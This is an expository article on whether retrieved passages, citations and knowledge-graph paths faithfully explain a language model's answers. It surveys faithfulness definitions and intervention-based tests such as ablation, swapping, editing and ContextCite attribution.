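# Does retrieved text explain a language model's answer? Faithfulness of passages, citations and knowledge-graph paths

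## What does it mean for retrieved text to explain a model's answer?

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, each time computing which piece is likely to come next. Training on a very large body of text stores facts in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so the model can complete the sentence "The capital of Germany is" without looking anything up. Researchers call these stored facts *parametric memory*, and an answer that draws on nothing else is a *closed-book answer*. Parametric memory goes out of date, and nobody can check a fact by looking it up there, as they could in a book.

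Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds a second source. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which joined a trained model to an outside collection of text. Usually, a user asks a question, and a search component called the retriever picks a few passages from the collection, typically those closest in meaning to the question. The system adds these passages, called the *retrieved context*, to the model's input along with the question. The model then writes an answer, and many systems show the passages, or numbered citations to them, beside it.

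The 2020 paper listed two advantages of this design. An operator can update what the system knows by replacing the collection, and people can inspect and interpret the knowledge that the system looks up. The second advantage is weaker than it sounds, because a passage shown next to an answer may not be the reason for that answer, even though readers will naturally assume it is.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) show why with a simple case in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. A user asks for the capital of Germany. The retriever finds a passage with the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model answers "Berlin" and cites the passage.

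### Knowledge graphs and paths

Some systems search a knowledge graph instead of a collection of documents. A knowledge graph stores facts as *triples*, each of which joins two entities by a relation, as in (Germany, capital, Berlin). *Explore-on-Graph* (2026) gives the standard notation: a graph is a set of triples (*s*, *r*, *o*), where *s* and *o* are entities and *r* is a relation. A *path* is a chain of triples in which each one starts from the entity where the one before it ended. The question about Germany needs a single triple. "What is the capital of the country where the Elbe reaches the sea?" needs a path of two:

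Elbe → *country of mouth* → Germany → *capital* → Berlin

Most language models take text as input, so the system has to write the triples out as text, and a path written this way is called a *verbalised path*. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, compared seven ways to write triples out. In the plainest, a triple about a Korean university becomes "Sungkyunkwan University country South Korea." Fifty triples took an average of 644 tokens (word pieces) in this style and 2,383 in the wordiest data format, but the choice made no measurable difference to accuracy on questions that needed several steps. Because a verbalised path is text in the model's input, whatever is true of passages as explanations is also true of it.

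In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) describe graph evidence as more structured and easier to audit, because retrieval follows explicit links. They worked mainly with "agentic" systems, in which the model decides at each step which entities to look up. Their agents visited ten to twelve entities per question and cited about two. Terrenzi and colleagues point out that a visited entity may not have influenced the answer. Still, two accurate citations could leave out much of what shaped it.

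### One answer, two possible origins

In the Berlin example, the model would very probably have answered "Berlin" without any passage. The answer may have come from the passage, or it may have come from parametric memory, with the model then attaching a document that seemed to fit, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalisation*. The user sees the same word and the same citation in both cases, so the output alone can't distinguish them. We need to know whether the passage affected the answer, and its presence in the input doesn't show this, because the model processes every word of its input anyway.

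Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, warn of a similar mistake in research on the internals of models. A translation model may encode the grammar of a sentence without using it to translate, so finding information in a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Likewise, a fact's presence in the context doesn't show that the model used it to answer.

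Models can also answer some harder questions than naming a famous capital from memory. Terrenzi and colleagues gave a mid-sized model 30 questions from a benchmark whose questions require several linked facts, and it answered five correctly without retrieval. They excluded those five from their later experiments because a correct answer would not show that the graph had contributed.

### Four properties that come apart

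There are at least four things one might want from the cited passage, and the literature mixes them up freely.

- *Faithfulness*: the passage, offered as an explanation, reflects what caused the model's output.
- *Support*: the passage backs the claim, whether or not the model used it. Many papers call this citation correctness.
- *Context adherence*: the answer agrees with the retrieved context as a whole.
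- *Plausibility*: a person finds the explanation convincing.

Variations on the Berlin example, several from Wallat and colleagues, show how the four differ. The second column lists what we assume about the model that nobody could observe from outside.

| Passage cited | How the answer arose | Faithfulness | Support | Context adherence | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Germany is Berlin" | The passage led the model to "Berlin" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
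| "The capital of Germany is Berlin" | Parametric memory supplied "Berlin" | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "Berlin has the best night-life", while another passage in the context names the capital | Parametric memory supplied "Berlin" | no | no | yes | at a glance |
| "Bonn is no longer the capital", with nothing else in the context | The passage steered the model from "Bonn" to "Berlin" | yes | no | no | partly |
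| "The capital of Germany is Bonn" (an error) | The passage led the model to "Bonn" | yes | yes | yes | no |

A passage can cause an answer, support it and agree with it even though the answer is wrong, as in the Bonn error.

The classic treatment of the gap between faithfulness and plausibility is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which concerns explanations of language software in general. One of its examples is a system with an extra component, trained on human-written justifications, that writes a justification for each decision. These justifications will tend to convince people, because training rewards that, but nothing ties them to how the system reached the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's real reasoning.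 An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst outcome of all. Citations can mislead in the same way. *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is* describes a 2025 experiment in which citations raised people's trust even when they were chosen at random.

Lyu and colleagues give two extreme examples. A printout of every number in the model would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody would find it convincing. If we instead asked people which parts of the input *they* would rely on and presented their reply as the model's reasoning, everybody would be convinced, even though the reply wouldn't explain anything about the model.

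Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Known correct answers cannot measure it either, because a model's wrong answers also have causes. Even an improvement in users' decisions is weak evidence. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. Jacovi and Goldberg would also treat the claim that a design is inherently interpretable, which is often made about citations and graph paths, as something to test.

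They also argued against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. Any explanation simplifies, so there will always be some input on which it departs from what the model did. It is more useful to ask how faithful a kind of explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. Retrieved passages might explain a system's answers about obscure companies rather well and its answers about European capitals badly.

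Several papers use "faithfulness" to mean context adherence. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, study models that add unsupported statements or contradict the context. Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, in *Generate but Verify*, describe answers as unfaithful to the passages. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, criticize others for confusing faithfulness to the evidence with factual truth. Graph research has its own variants. *PathRouter* (2026) scores "path faithfulness" partly by overlap with the supporting facts that a dataset lists for each question, and Canedo's "evidence faithfulness" is the share of cited triples that occur in the supplied graph. These measures are sensible, but a model that recalled "Berlin"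 from training and cited the right passage or triple would pass all of them, so a high score doesn't show whether the retrieved text caused the answer.

### When is a citation faithful?

Wallat and colleagues carried the causal idea over to citations. They distinguish the *statement*, the words that carry the citation ("Berlin"), from the underlying *claim* ("Berlin is the capital of Germany"). A citation of a document is faithful, on their definition, if

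- the document is among those the system retrieved,
- the document supports the claim, and
- the document causally affected the claim.

This is stricter than faithfulness in the plain causal sense, because it also requires the passage to support the answer. In the table above, the passage about Bonn no longer being the capital influenced the answer, but citing it would still fail because it doesn't support that answer. The extra requirement seems right for something that looks like a footnote, because people expect a footnote to support the sentence it is attached to.

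Some designs cannot meet the causal condition. If a system writes its answer first and then searches for supporting documents, those documents cannot have contributed to the answer, however well they back it. If the model sees the documents and writes its citations along with the answer, the citations may be faithful but are not guaranteed to be. When an answer comes from parametric memory, Wallat and colleagues propose that the system leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source.

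The definition does not tell anyone how to check causal influence, so they add two conditions that any faithful citation has to meet.

1. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, either the statement must change or the process behind it must, with the model turning to another document or to its memory.
2. If someone adds irrelevant documents to the context and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

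The second half of the first condition is important and easy to overlook. Suppose an experimenter edits the passage to read "Bonn" and the model still answers "Berlin". The original passage may have produced the original answer, with the model relying on memory only once the passage contradicted it. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence against the citation than it seems. Wallat and colleagues judged that testing the first condition directly would require more insight into a model's internal workings than current techniques give. They tested only the second condition, by pasting a stray phrase into documents, and the model cited those documents in 12 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of document. They acknowledge that this test assumes the inserted text doesn't affect the rest of the model's processing.

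A citation that fails either condition is unfaithful, but one that meets both may still be a post-rationalisation. The definition also sets no threshold for "causally affected". If a passage raises the probability of "Berlin" from 98 to 99 per cent, it has affected the answer, but few people would call it the reason. Jacovi and Goldberg's graded notion of faithfulness handles such a case better than a three-part checklist.

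### Who needs which property

Someone who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital of Germany needs a trustworthy source that supports the answer. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call this corroborative attribution and distinguish it from contributive attribution, which identifies what helped to produce the output. They define contributive attribution for training data, but the distinction also applies to retrieved context. Corroboration doesn't depend on which model gave the answer, because the same sources would support it equally well, so a post-rationalised citation does this reader no harm.

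Wallat and colleagues think it isn't enough for a source to support the claim in fields like law and medicine, where the documents are complex and a simple check may be inconclusive. Readers then rely on the source's reputation, but a clinical guideline's reputation is no reason to trust an answer that came from somewhere else. This argument seems good for a conclusion that draws on forty pages, but poor for a fact the reader can confirm in a single sentence.

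A developer fixing a wrong answer needs a faithful explanation. If the system answers "Bonn" because of an outdated passage, the developer needs to fix the document collection or the retriever, but if the answer came from parametric memory, cleaning up the collection won't help. Aglionby and Teufel (2022), in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, argue that faithful explanations are the most useful kind for debugging even when they are implausible, since an odd but accurate explanation signals that something in the model may need to change. The developer first has to establish that the explanation is faithful because, as Lyu and colleagues observe, an absurd-looking explanation can mean either that the model reasons strangely or that the explanation misreports its reasoning. Worledge and colleagues would say the developer also needs sources that support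 the answer, because methods that trace influence can find sources whose content is unrelated to the output.

Faithfulness matters most to an auditor who has to predict when a system will fail. Canedo gave six models the graph facts for a different question and also let them use their own knowledge. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer, answers scored 0.551 where the model could already answer without a graph and 0.006 where it could not. An auditor who tested the system on well-known public facts would conclude that it handles bad retrieval tolerably well. But on a company's private graph, full of entities that no training text mentions, the model would have no knowledge of its own to fall back on.

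## How do researchers test whether the model relied on the text?

Nearly all the evidence about reliance comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes the text, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the answer changes. Canedo, for example, gave models the graph facts for a different question. Researchers need these experiments because the output alone can't show whether the model relied on the text. If the answer changes with the passage, the model must have used the passage somehow. The model probably didn't need the passage if the answer stays the same, although that conclusion can be wrong for several reasons.

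Let *q* be the question, *C* the whole retrieved context, *E* the part of *C* that the system displays as its explanation (such as a path or a cited passage), and *y* the model's answer given *q* and all of *C*. Researchers compute the probability the model assigns to *y*, written p(*y* | *q*, *C*), then change *C* and compute it again. If a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, researchers instead count how often the answer changes, or how often it is correct.

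### Taking the text out, or leaving only the text in

The simplest test deletes *E* and runs the model again, which researchers call *ablation*. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned it into a standard score. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the snippets of text that justify each correct answer. Its measure of how much the model needed a snippet is

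comprehensiveness = p(*y* | *q*, *C*) − p(*y* | *q*, *C* without *E*)

A high value means that the model was less confident without the explanation, which is evidence of reliance. A value near zero is evidence against it. A negative value means that the model was more confident without the explanation, which would be odd if the explanation was the reason for the answer.

The opposite test deletes everything except *E*:

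sufficiency score = p(*y* | *q*, *C*) − p(*y* | *q*, *E*)

A low score is good here because it means the model's output is nearly the same when it is given only the explanation. This is easy to misread, and some later papers reverse the scale so that higher is better.

The two scores detect different faults. If an answer needs two triples and the system displays only one, comprehensiveness is high because removing that triple damages the answer, but the sufficiency score is bad because the triple can't produce the answer alone. If two passages both state the answer and the system displays only one, sufficiency is excellent, but comprehensiveness is close to zero because the model can still use the other passage.

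A system can do well on both measures by displaying the whole context as *E*, since sufficiency is then exactly zero and comprehensiveness is as high as removing the context can make it. DeYoung and colleagues address this by fixing the length. When a method ranks the words of a text by importance, they remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent in turn and average the results. Comparisons of citation systems need a similar rule, because otherwise a system that cites ten passages will tend to beat one that cites two.

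Researchers can also run these tests by checking only whether the model's answers are correct. *CoverSynth* (2026), which generates test questions for retrieval systems, measures how often a model answers correctly from the intended evidence and how often removing one piece of that evidence makes it fail. Given only the intended evidence, the model correctly answered just 61 per cent of a set of technical questions written by people. So a failed keep-only test may just mean that the model couldn't work out the answer.

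### Swapping, editing and padding

Researchers can also replace the retrieved text with text retrieved for a different question, which avoids the gap that deletion leaves. Canedo tested this swap with two prompts. With a permissive prompt, which let models add their own knowledge, answers scored 0.627 with the right facts and 0.231 with the wrong ones. With a strict prompt, which told models to use only the supplied facts, the score fell from 0.579 to 0.005. A large fall is evidence that the models had been using the right facts, and any score that remains after the swap must come from memory or luck.

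However, the swap both removes useful facts and adds distracting ones, which may lead the model to miss a question it could have answered without them. Canedo points out that isolating the effect of distraction would require comparing wrong facts with no facts under the same prompt, and that the study did not do this. The nearest available comparison gave a difference of 0.068, and two of the six models scored higher with the wrong facts than with none.

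Editing the decisive fact is a sharper test, because it predicts a particular new answer. *Search From the Start* (2026) tests its model, QueryLM, with a passage that moves Albert Einstein's birth from 1879 to 1889. The measure is

log P(original) − log P(edited)

which is positive while the model prefers 1879 and negative once it prefers 1889. If a model gives 1879 a probability of 0.8 and 1889 a probability of 0.1, the difference is about 2.1. If the edited passage changes these to 0.5 and 0.4, it drops to about 0.2. The model still answers 1879, but the passage has clearly had an effect. In the experiments, both true and edited passages pulled QueryLM further towards their own values than they pulled the baseline models. QueryLM was also worse at answering with no context, which fits the idea that it leans more on what it reads.

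When researchers edit a famous fact and the answer doesn't change, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may have answered from memory despite the edit, as in the "Bonn" case. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) avoids this problem by using invented facts. It studies a method that stores a document in a small add-on to the model instead of in the prompt, but its test would also work for text in the prompt. The experimenters make two copies of a passage that differ only in the fact that answers the question, replacing it in each copy with a different invented name, number or date. They then ask the model the same question with each copy. The model can't know either value from memory, so if each answer matches the value in its copy, the model must have used the text.

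The last common test adds irrelevant text, which shouldn't change the answer if the model relies on the relevant text. Canedo kept the prompt at 50 triples, always included the path to the answer, and replaced all the other triples with facts from an unrelated question. The score changed by only 0.003. This result alone is weak evidence of reliance, because a model that ignored the graph would also score about the same. Combined with the collapse after the swap, it suggests that the models used the path and little else. The share of cited triples that matched the supplied graph fell slightly, from 0.914 to 0.888, so citations can get worse even when the answers stay about the same.

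### A worked example

Suppose a system displays a graph path as the reason for its answer, and a researcher runs the model four times. This table gives invented results for a question about a well-known fact (middle column) and a question about an obscure one (right-hand column).

| | Well-known fact | Obscure fact |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the full context | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability without the path | 0.85 | 0.20 |
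| Probability with the path alone | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Probability closed-book | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Sufficiency score | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gain from the path over closed-book | 0.04 | 0.78 |

The path has an apparently good sufficiency score of 0.02 in both cases, but for the well-known fact it adds only 0.04 to the 0.84 the model reaches with no text. Even an empty explanation would score 0.06 for that fact, which few people would consider bad.

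Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found this in real data. One of their models classified Wikipedia comments as personal attacks or harmless, and it labelled an empty input "no attack". People had highlighted nothing in the harmless comments because there was no attack to mark. In one such case, the empty explanation scored 0.971 for sufficiency, where 1 is perfect.

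They correct for this by measuring the *null difference*, the gap between the model's probability with the full input and with no input. In the example, it is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. They then express the other scores as shares of the null difference. Removing the path lowers the probability by 0.05, or 83 per cent of the null difference, and the path alone raises it by 0.04, or 67 per cent.

These percentages are useful, but they can mislead if they are reported without the null difference. For the obscure fact, the null difference is 0.80 and removing the path eliminates 88 per cent of it, hardly more than the 83 per cent for the well-known fact. The path accounts for most of the context's contribution in both cases, but that contribution is large only for the obscure fact. The percentages are also fragile when the null difference is small. If the closed-book probability for the well-known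 fact were 0.87 instead of 0.84, the path's share would fall from 67 to 33 per cent.

### What a sound test needs

The example shows why a test needs a closed-book baseline, and Canedo's study shows why the baseline must use the same prompt as the runs it is compared with. In an early version, the runs with a graph used a strict prompt, while those without one used a prompt that let the model answer freely. Graph facts seemed to lower scores by 0.082 on three-step questions and 0.338 on four-step questions, but this was an artefact of the different prompts. With no facts supplied, models scored 0.299 under the permissive prompt and only 0.035 under the strict one, because they followed its instruction to use nothing but the supplied facts. When both arms used the strict prompt, the graph raised scores by 0.268 at three steps and 0.147 at four, though the four-step result rests on only twelve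 questions, too few to be sure. Canedo retracted the claim that graph facts hurt.

The instruction should be the same in both arms. But the 0.035 from a strict closed-book run plainly doesn't measure what these models know. I would want a matched baseline reported to show what the text added under that instruction, and an unrestricted one to show what memory could have supplied.

A test also needs to compare removing the explanation with removing the same amount of other text, because any deletion shortens the context and may confuse the model. Terrenzi and colleagues deleted the entities that their graph-searching agent had cited and, in a separate run, an equal number of random items that it had not cited. Accuracy on 25 questions fell from 76 per cent to 36 per cent without the cited entities, but rose to 84 per cent without the uncited items. This is good evidence that the agent needed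 something it had cited.

The same control can also show that an explanation is little better than a random one. DeYoung and colleagues tested a fact-checking model with several methods of ranking words by importance. Ranking by "attention", the weights a model uses when it combines words, gave a comprehensiveness of 0.037, while random rankings averaged 0.034. LIME, which perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the results, reached 0.212. Without the random average, a reader might have mistaken 0.037 for a weak effect.

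A model's output can also vary when its input stays the same, so a test needs a rerun with the text intact. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature zero, which is meant to make a model always pick its most likely continuation. GPT-4o-mini still gave distinct outputs in about 24 per cent of runs, and a small Llama model in about 9 per cent. Many of these differences are only in wording, but a test that counts changed outputs would include them. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the variation in probabilities is negligible near 0 and 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so a fall from 0.55 to 0.50 is more likely to be random variation than a fall from 0.99 to 0.94.

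Terrenzi and colleagues did not include such a rerun. Removing random items changed 30.7 per cent of their agent's outputs, but some of those changes may have occurred because the agent took a different route through the graph on a fresh attempt. The rise from 76 to 84 per cent is a difference of two questions, while the fall to 36 per cent is a difference of ten, which noise alone is unlikely to explain.

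Finally, the test should include some questions that the model can't answer from memory. Researchers can find them by filtering, as Terrenzi and colleagues did. Canedo repeated the irrelevant-text test on 48 questions where the models had scored zero unaided, and got much the same result. Filtering is imperfect because a model that fails a question may still know some of the facts needed to answer it. For example, it might know the capital of Germany but not where the Elbe reaches the sea.

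Researchers can instead invent the facts. *Encode Once, Answer Many* uses passages about fictional people and places, and checks that the model answers at chance without them. But invented passages can be easier or harder than real ones, so a gap in performance between the two may have nothing to do with memory. *MemoReason* (2026) addresses this by filling the same templates with either real or fictitious details, which keeps the document structure and the logic of each question fixed. Questions about invented facts show that a model can work from the text, but not whether it does so when it also knows the answer, which is the situation users face with most public facts.

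### Objections to these tests

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that if an experimenter replaces words in the input and a trained model's prediction changes, the replacement clearly caused the change. A model trained on such altered inputs might predict differently, but it would be a different model. They therefore reject this form of an old objection to ablation: a sentence with five words missing may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model might do badly because the input is strange and not because information was lost.

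Hase and colleagues think the main problem is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike its training data, a model's behaviour depends partly on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. They imagine a model that judges the sentiment of single words and is tested by replacing each word with a placeholder symbol that never occurred in training. Every importance score then depends on how the model reacts to that one symbol, about which it has learned nothing.

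They add copies of the inputs, with parts removed, to the training data so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to the model. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. It doesn't help someone testing a finished commercial model. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes another solution, which is to replace the removed part with something that could realistically have appeared there.

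I think the objection is weaker for retrieved text than for single words, because a prompt with four passages instead of five looks ordinary. But changing whole passages can also leave clues. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) warns that deleting the evidence, or pairing it with an unrelated question, alters features such as word overlap and the position of the evidence. If a model ignores a passage about penguins when asked for Germany's capital, this shows only that it can detect a change of subject. A passage about Germany that doesn't name the capital would be a harder and more informative substitute.

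Duplicated evidence causes a different problem. If two passages both name Berlin, removing either one changes nothing, which could be misread as showing that neither mattered. Carton and colleagues give an example in which a person had marked one insult in a comment and missed another. The marked insult scored a perfect 1.0 for sufficiency (the keep-only test) but 0.001 for comprehensiveness (the removal test). Researchers usually respond by running the keep-only test as well, or by removing the duplicates together. Methods that score individual passages can also divide the credit between duplicates.

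Parametric memory can also duplicate information in the passage, and it can't be removed by editing the prompt. Suppose the model took "Berlin" from the passage but would otherwise have recalled it from memory. Removing the passage leaves the answer unchanged, just as it would if the model had not used the passage. A high closed-book probability shows that memory would have been enough to produce the answer, but not that the model relied on it. For well-known facts, these tests therefore often can't establish whether the answer came from the passage or from memory.

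An unchanged answer can also conceal a change in confidence. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that a test which only records the top answer will count a move from 49 to 51 per cent as an effect and ignore a move from 1 to 49 per cent. They recommend the *total variation distance*, which adds up the changes in probability over all the possible answers and halves the sum:

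TVD = ½ Σ |P(*x*) − Q(*x*)|

P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after the change. With two possible answers, the move from 49 to 51 per cent has a distance of 0.02 and the move from 1 to 49 per cent has one of 0.48. This works well for multiple-choice questions, but a paragraph of free text has no short list of possible answers to sum over.

Removing text can show that an answer depends on it, but not how the model used it. This seems to be the hardest objection to answer. For example, if an answer disappears when the path from the Elbe to Germany to Berlin is removed, the model may have followed both steps, or it may have picked the only capital city in the context. Editing the context can narrow down the possibilities. Researchers could include the capitals of both Germany and Poland and change the first triple so that the Elbe reaches the sea in Poland. A model that follows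 the path should now answer "Warsaw", while one that relies on memory should still answer "Berlin". An answer of "Warsaw" would rule out the simplest explanations, but it would leave open how the model combined the two facts.

### A study of explanations placed in the prompt

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied deletion and editing to explanations written by people and by language models, which they put into the prompt as part of six worked examples. The explanations did not come from a retriever, but like retrieved passages they were supplied to influence an answer, and the study gives evidence on how far two reasonable tests agree. It covered four models (GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and a Mistral model) and six benchmarks, from common-sense questions to school mathematics, with five runs of each set-up.

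The redaction test applies to explanations that a model wrote for its own answers. The model names the five most important words in its explanation. The experimenters remove all five at once and ask the question again, with the option of replying "insufficient". If the model picks an answer anyway, the score is zero. If it replies "insufficient", they remove the words one at a time, and the score is the share of these attempts on which it again replies "insufficient", so three out of five would give 0.6. They average this score with two others, which measure whether questions generated from the explanation can be answered using it and whether the model's choice changes when the explanation is rewritten to favour another option.

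In the separate edit test, the model makes the smallest edits to its explanation that would support a different answer. It then answers the original question in a fresh session, with the edited explanation as context. Under this test's stricter criterion, the explanation counts as faithful only if the model switches to the intended answer.

To compare the two measures, Dhaini and colleagues labelled roughly the top quarter of the averaged scores in each dataset "faithful" and the rest "unfaithful". The two measures' labels disagreed for 50.4 per cent of explanations, about as often as two coin tosses would differ. For individual models and benchmarks, the figure ranged from 35.8 to 67.2 per cent. Some of the disagreement comes from the cut-off, which is relative, while the edit test has a fixed pass mark. Even so, agreement is poor for two measures that share a name, especially since the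 averaged score includes its own edit test.

There are reasons to doubt that either test shows what role an explanation played in the original answer. The redaction test depends on the model abstaining when it lacks information, and models are bad at this. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, twelve models answered between 40.0 and 99.3 per cent of questions with insufficient evidence, despite an instruction to abstain. A zero may therefore reflect a failure to abstain. The edit test shows that the model follows the text it is given, which is enough for judging a retrieved passage. It is weaker evidence that an explanation written after an answer gave the real reasons for that answer. Dhaini and colleagues say that their metrics don't directly reveal the model's hidden reasoning.

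They also used the measures to choose which self-written explanations to put in the prompt. Picking the most faithful ones raised average accuracy by about one percentage point over a random choice, whichever measure they used. Picking the least faithful lowered it by 3.5 or 4.1 points, depending on the measure. Individual results varied much more than these averages. On the mathematics benchmark, selection by the edit test raised the larger Llama model's accuracy by 37.1 points and lowered the Mistral model's by 40.5.

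A swap test gave more consistent results. Dhaini and colleagues kept the worked examples fixed but swapped their explanations, so that each example had one written for a different question from the same benchmark. Average accuracy fell by 3.8 points for the models' own explanations and by 10.2 points for those written by GPT-4o-mini. Explanations from a different benchmark lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. The models were evidently using some of the content, but they still answered most questions correctly when the explanations were unrelated to the examples.

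## How is an answer traced to particular passages or facts?

The tests so far check whether an answer depends on an explanation that the system displays, such as a cited passage. If the system displays no explanation, or the developer does not trust the one it gives, the developer may want to find out which parts of the retrieved text influenced the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this task *context attribution*. A context attribution method splits the context into parts (documents, sentences or even single words) and scores each part by its influence on the answer.

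These scores should behave differently from citations when the model makes a mistake or answers from memory. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the misread sentence should score highly even though it doesn't support the answer. If it answers from parametric memory, no sentence should score highly, not even one that states the answer word for word.

### Removing one passage at a time

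The simplest method, *leave-one-out*, removes each passage in turn and records how far the probability of the answer falls. This amounts to computing comprehensiveness for every passage instead of only the displayed one. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) describes a variant that removes one sentence at a time and measures how much the model's whole probability distribution shifts at each word of the answer.

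Like any test that removes a single passage, leave-one-out fails when the context contains duplicates. Suppose that passages A and B both state the answer, and that the model gives the answer a probability of 0.30 with neither passage and 0.90 with either or both. Then

score of A = p(both) − p(B only) = 0.90 − 0.90 = 0

and B also scores 0, although the two passages together raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.90.

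*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, solve this problem. Imagine adding the passages to an empty context one at a time and crediting each with the rise in probability when it arrives. A passage's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Here there are only two:

- If A comes first, A gets 0.60 and B gets 0.
- If B comes first, B gets 0.60 and A gets 0.

Each passage therefore has a Shapley value of (0.60 + 0) / 2 = 0.30. Shapley values always add up to the contribution of the whole context, which here is 0.60.

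However, Shapley values don't show how the passages combine. The table compares the duplicates with two other invented cases.

| Relation between A and B | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Leave-one-out score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Separate pieces of evidence | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
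| Two steps of a path, useless alone | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Shapley values alone don't show whether one passage would have been enough or whether the model needed both. This matters for graph paths, where the claim is that the steps work together.

Computing exact Shapley values is also impractical for most contexts, because it requires a run for every possible subset. In HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions combine facts from two documents, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted an average of 42 sentences per context, which gives about 4.4 trillion subsets. Even leave-one-out requires a run for every sentence, and some of the Wikipedia articles in their tests had more than 800 sentences.

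### Estimating influence from random removals

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, estimates all the scores from a few dozen runs:

1. Split the context into sentences and draw a random subset, keeping each sentence with probability ½.
2. Give the model the question and this subset, and compute the probability of the original answer. The model doesn't write a new one.
3. Repeat this at least 32 times.
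4. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which sentences were present.

The fitted model has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

where *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if it was missing. The weight *wᵢ* is the sentence's score. The expression on the left, called the logit, stretches probabilities over the whole number line, which suits a linear model better than a scale that stops at 0 and 1.

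One ContextCite example has 98 sentences but only 32 runs, too few for ordinary regression to determine 98 weights. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This works if only a few sentences matter to any given statement, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was usually true.

The tests of ContextCite used news summaries and two question-answering benchmarks, with two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell after removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of new random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. It also found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, a standard way of approximating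 Shapley values, especially with few runs.

In the duplicate example, an ordinary linear fit to the plain probabilities over all four subsets would give A and B weights of 0.30 each, the same as their Shapley values. The two methods diverge as the number of copies grows, because a copy affects the answer only if the subset contains no other copy, and such subsets soon become rare. With five copies, each has a Shapley value of 0.12 but a linear weight of only about 0.04, which LASSO's penalty could easily reduce to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected duplicates to cause problems and advise users to check the fitted model against removals it wasn't fitted to.

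Long paths cause the opposite problem. If an answer needs all four steps of a path, a random subset contains all four only one time in sixteen. Only about two of 32 runs would include the full path on average, so the scores would rest on very little evidence. A linear model also has no term for facts that work only in combination. It would predict that each step adds something alone, even though three of the four steps are no better than none.

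### Reading the model's internals

Attributing an answer with ContextCite using 32 removals takes about 32 times as much computation as producing the answer, although the runs can happen in parallel and one set of runs is enough to attribute every statement in the answer. Other methods avoid most of these runs by using values from inside the model, usually attention weights or gradients. A gradient measures how much an output would change if the numbers representing an input word changed very slightly.

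*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, which works in two steps. It first selects the words of the answer whose predictions change unusually much when the context is removed. For each selected word, it then finds the word the model would have written without the context, such as "PC" instead of "smaller" in one example. MIRAGE computes the gradient of the difference between the two words' probabilities with respect to each word of the context, and cites the documents that contain the words with the largest gradients.

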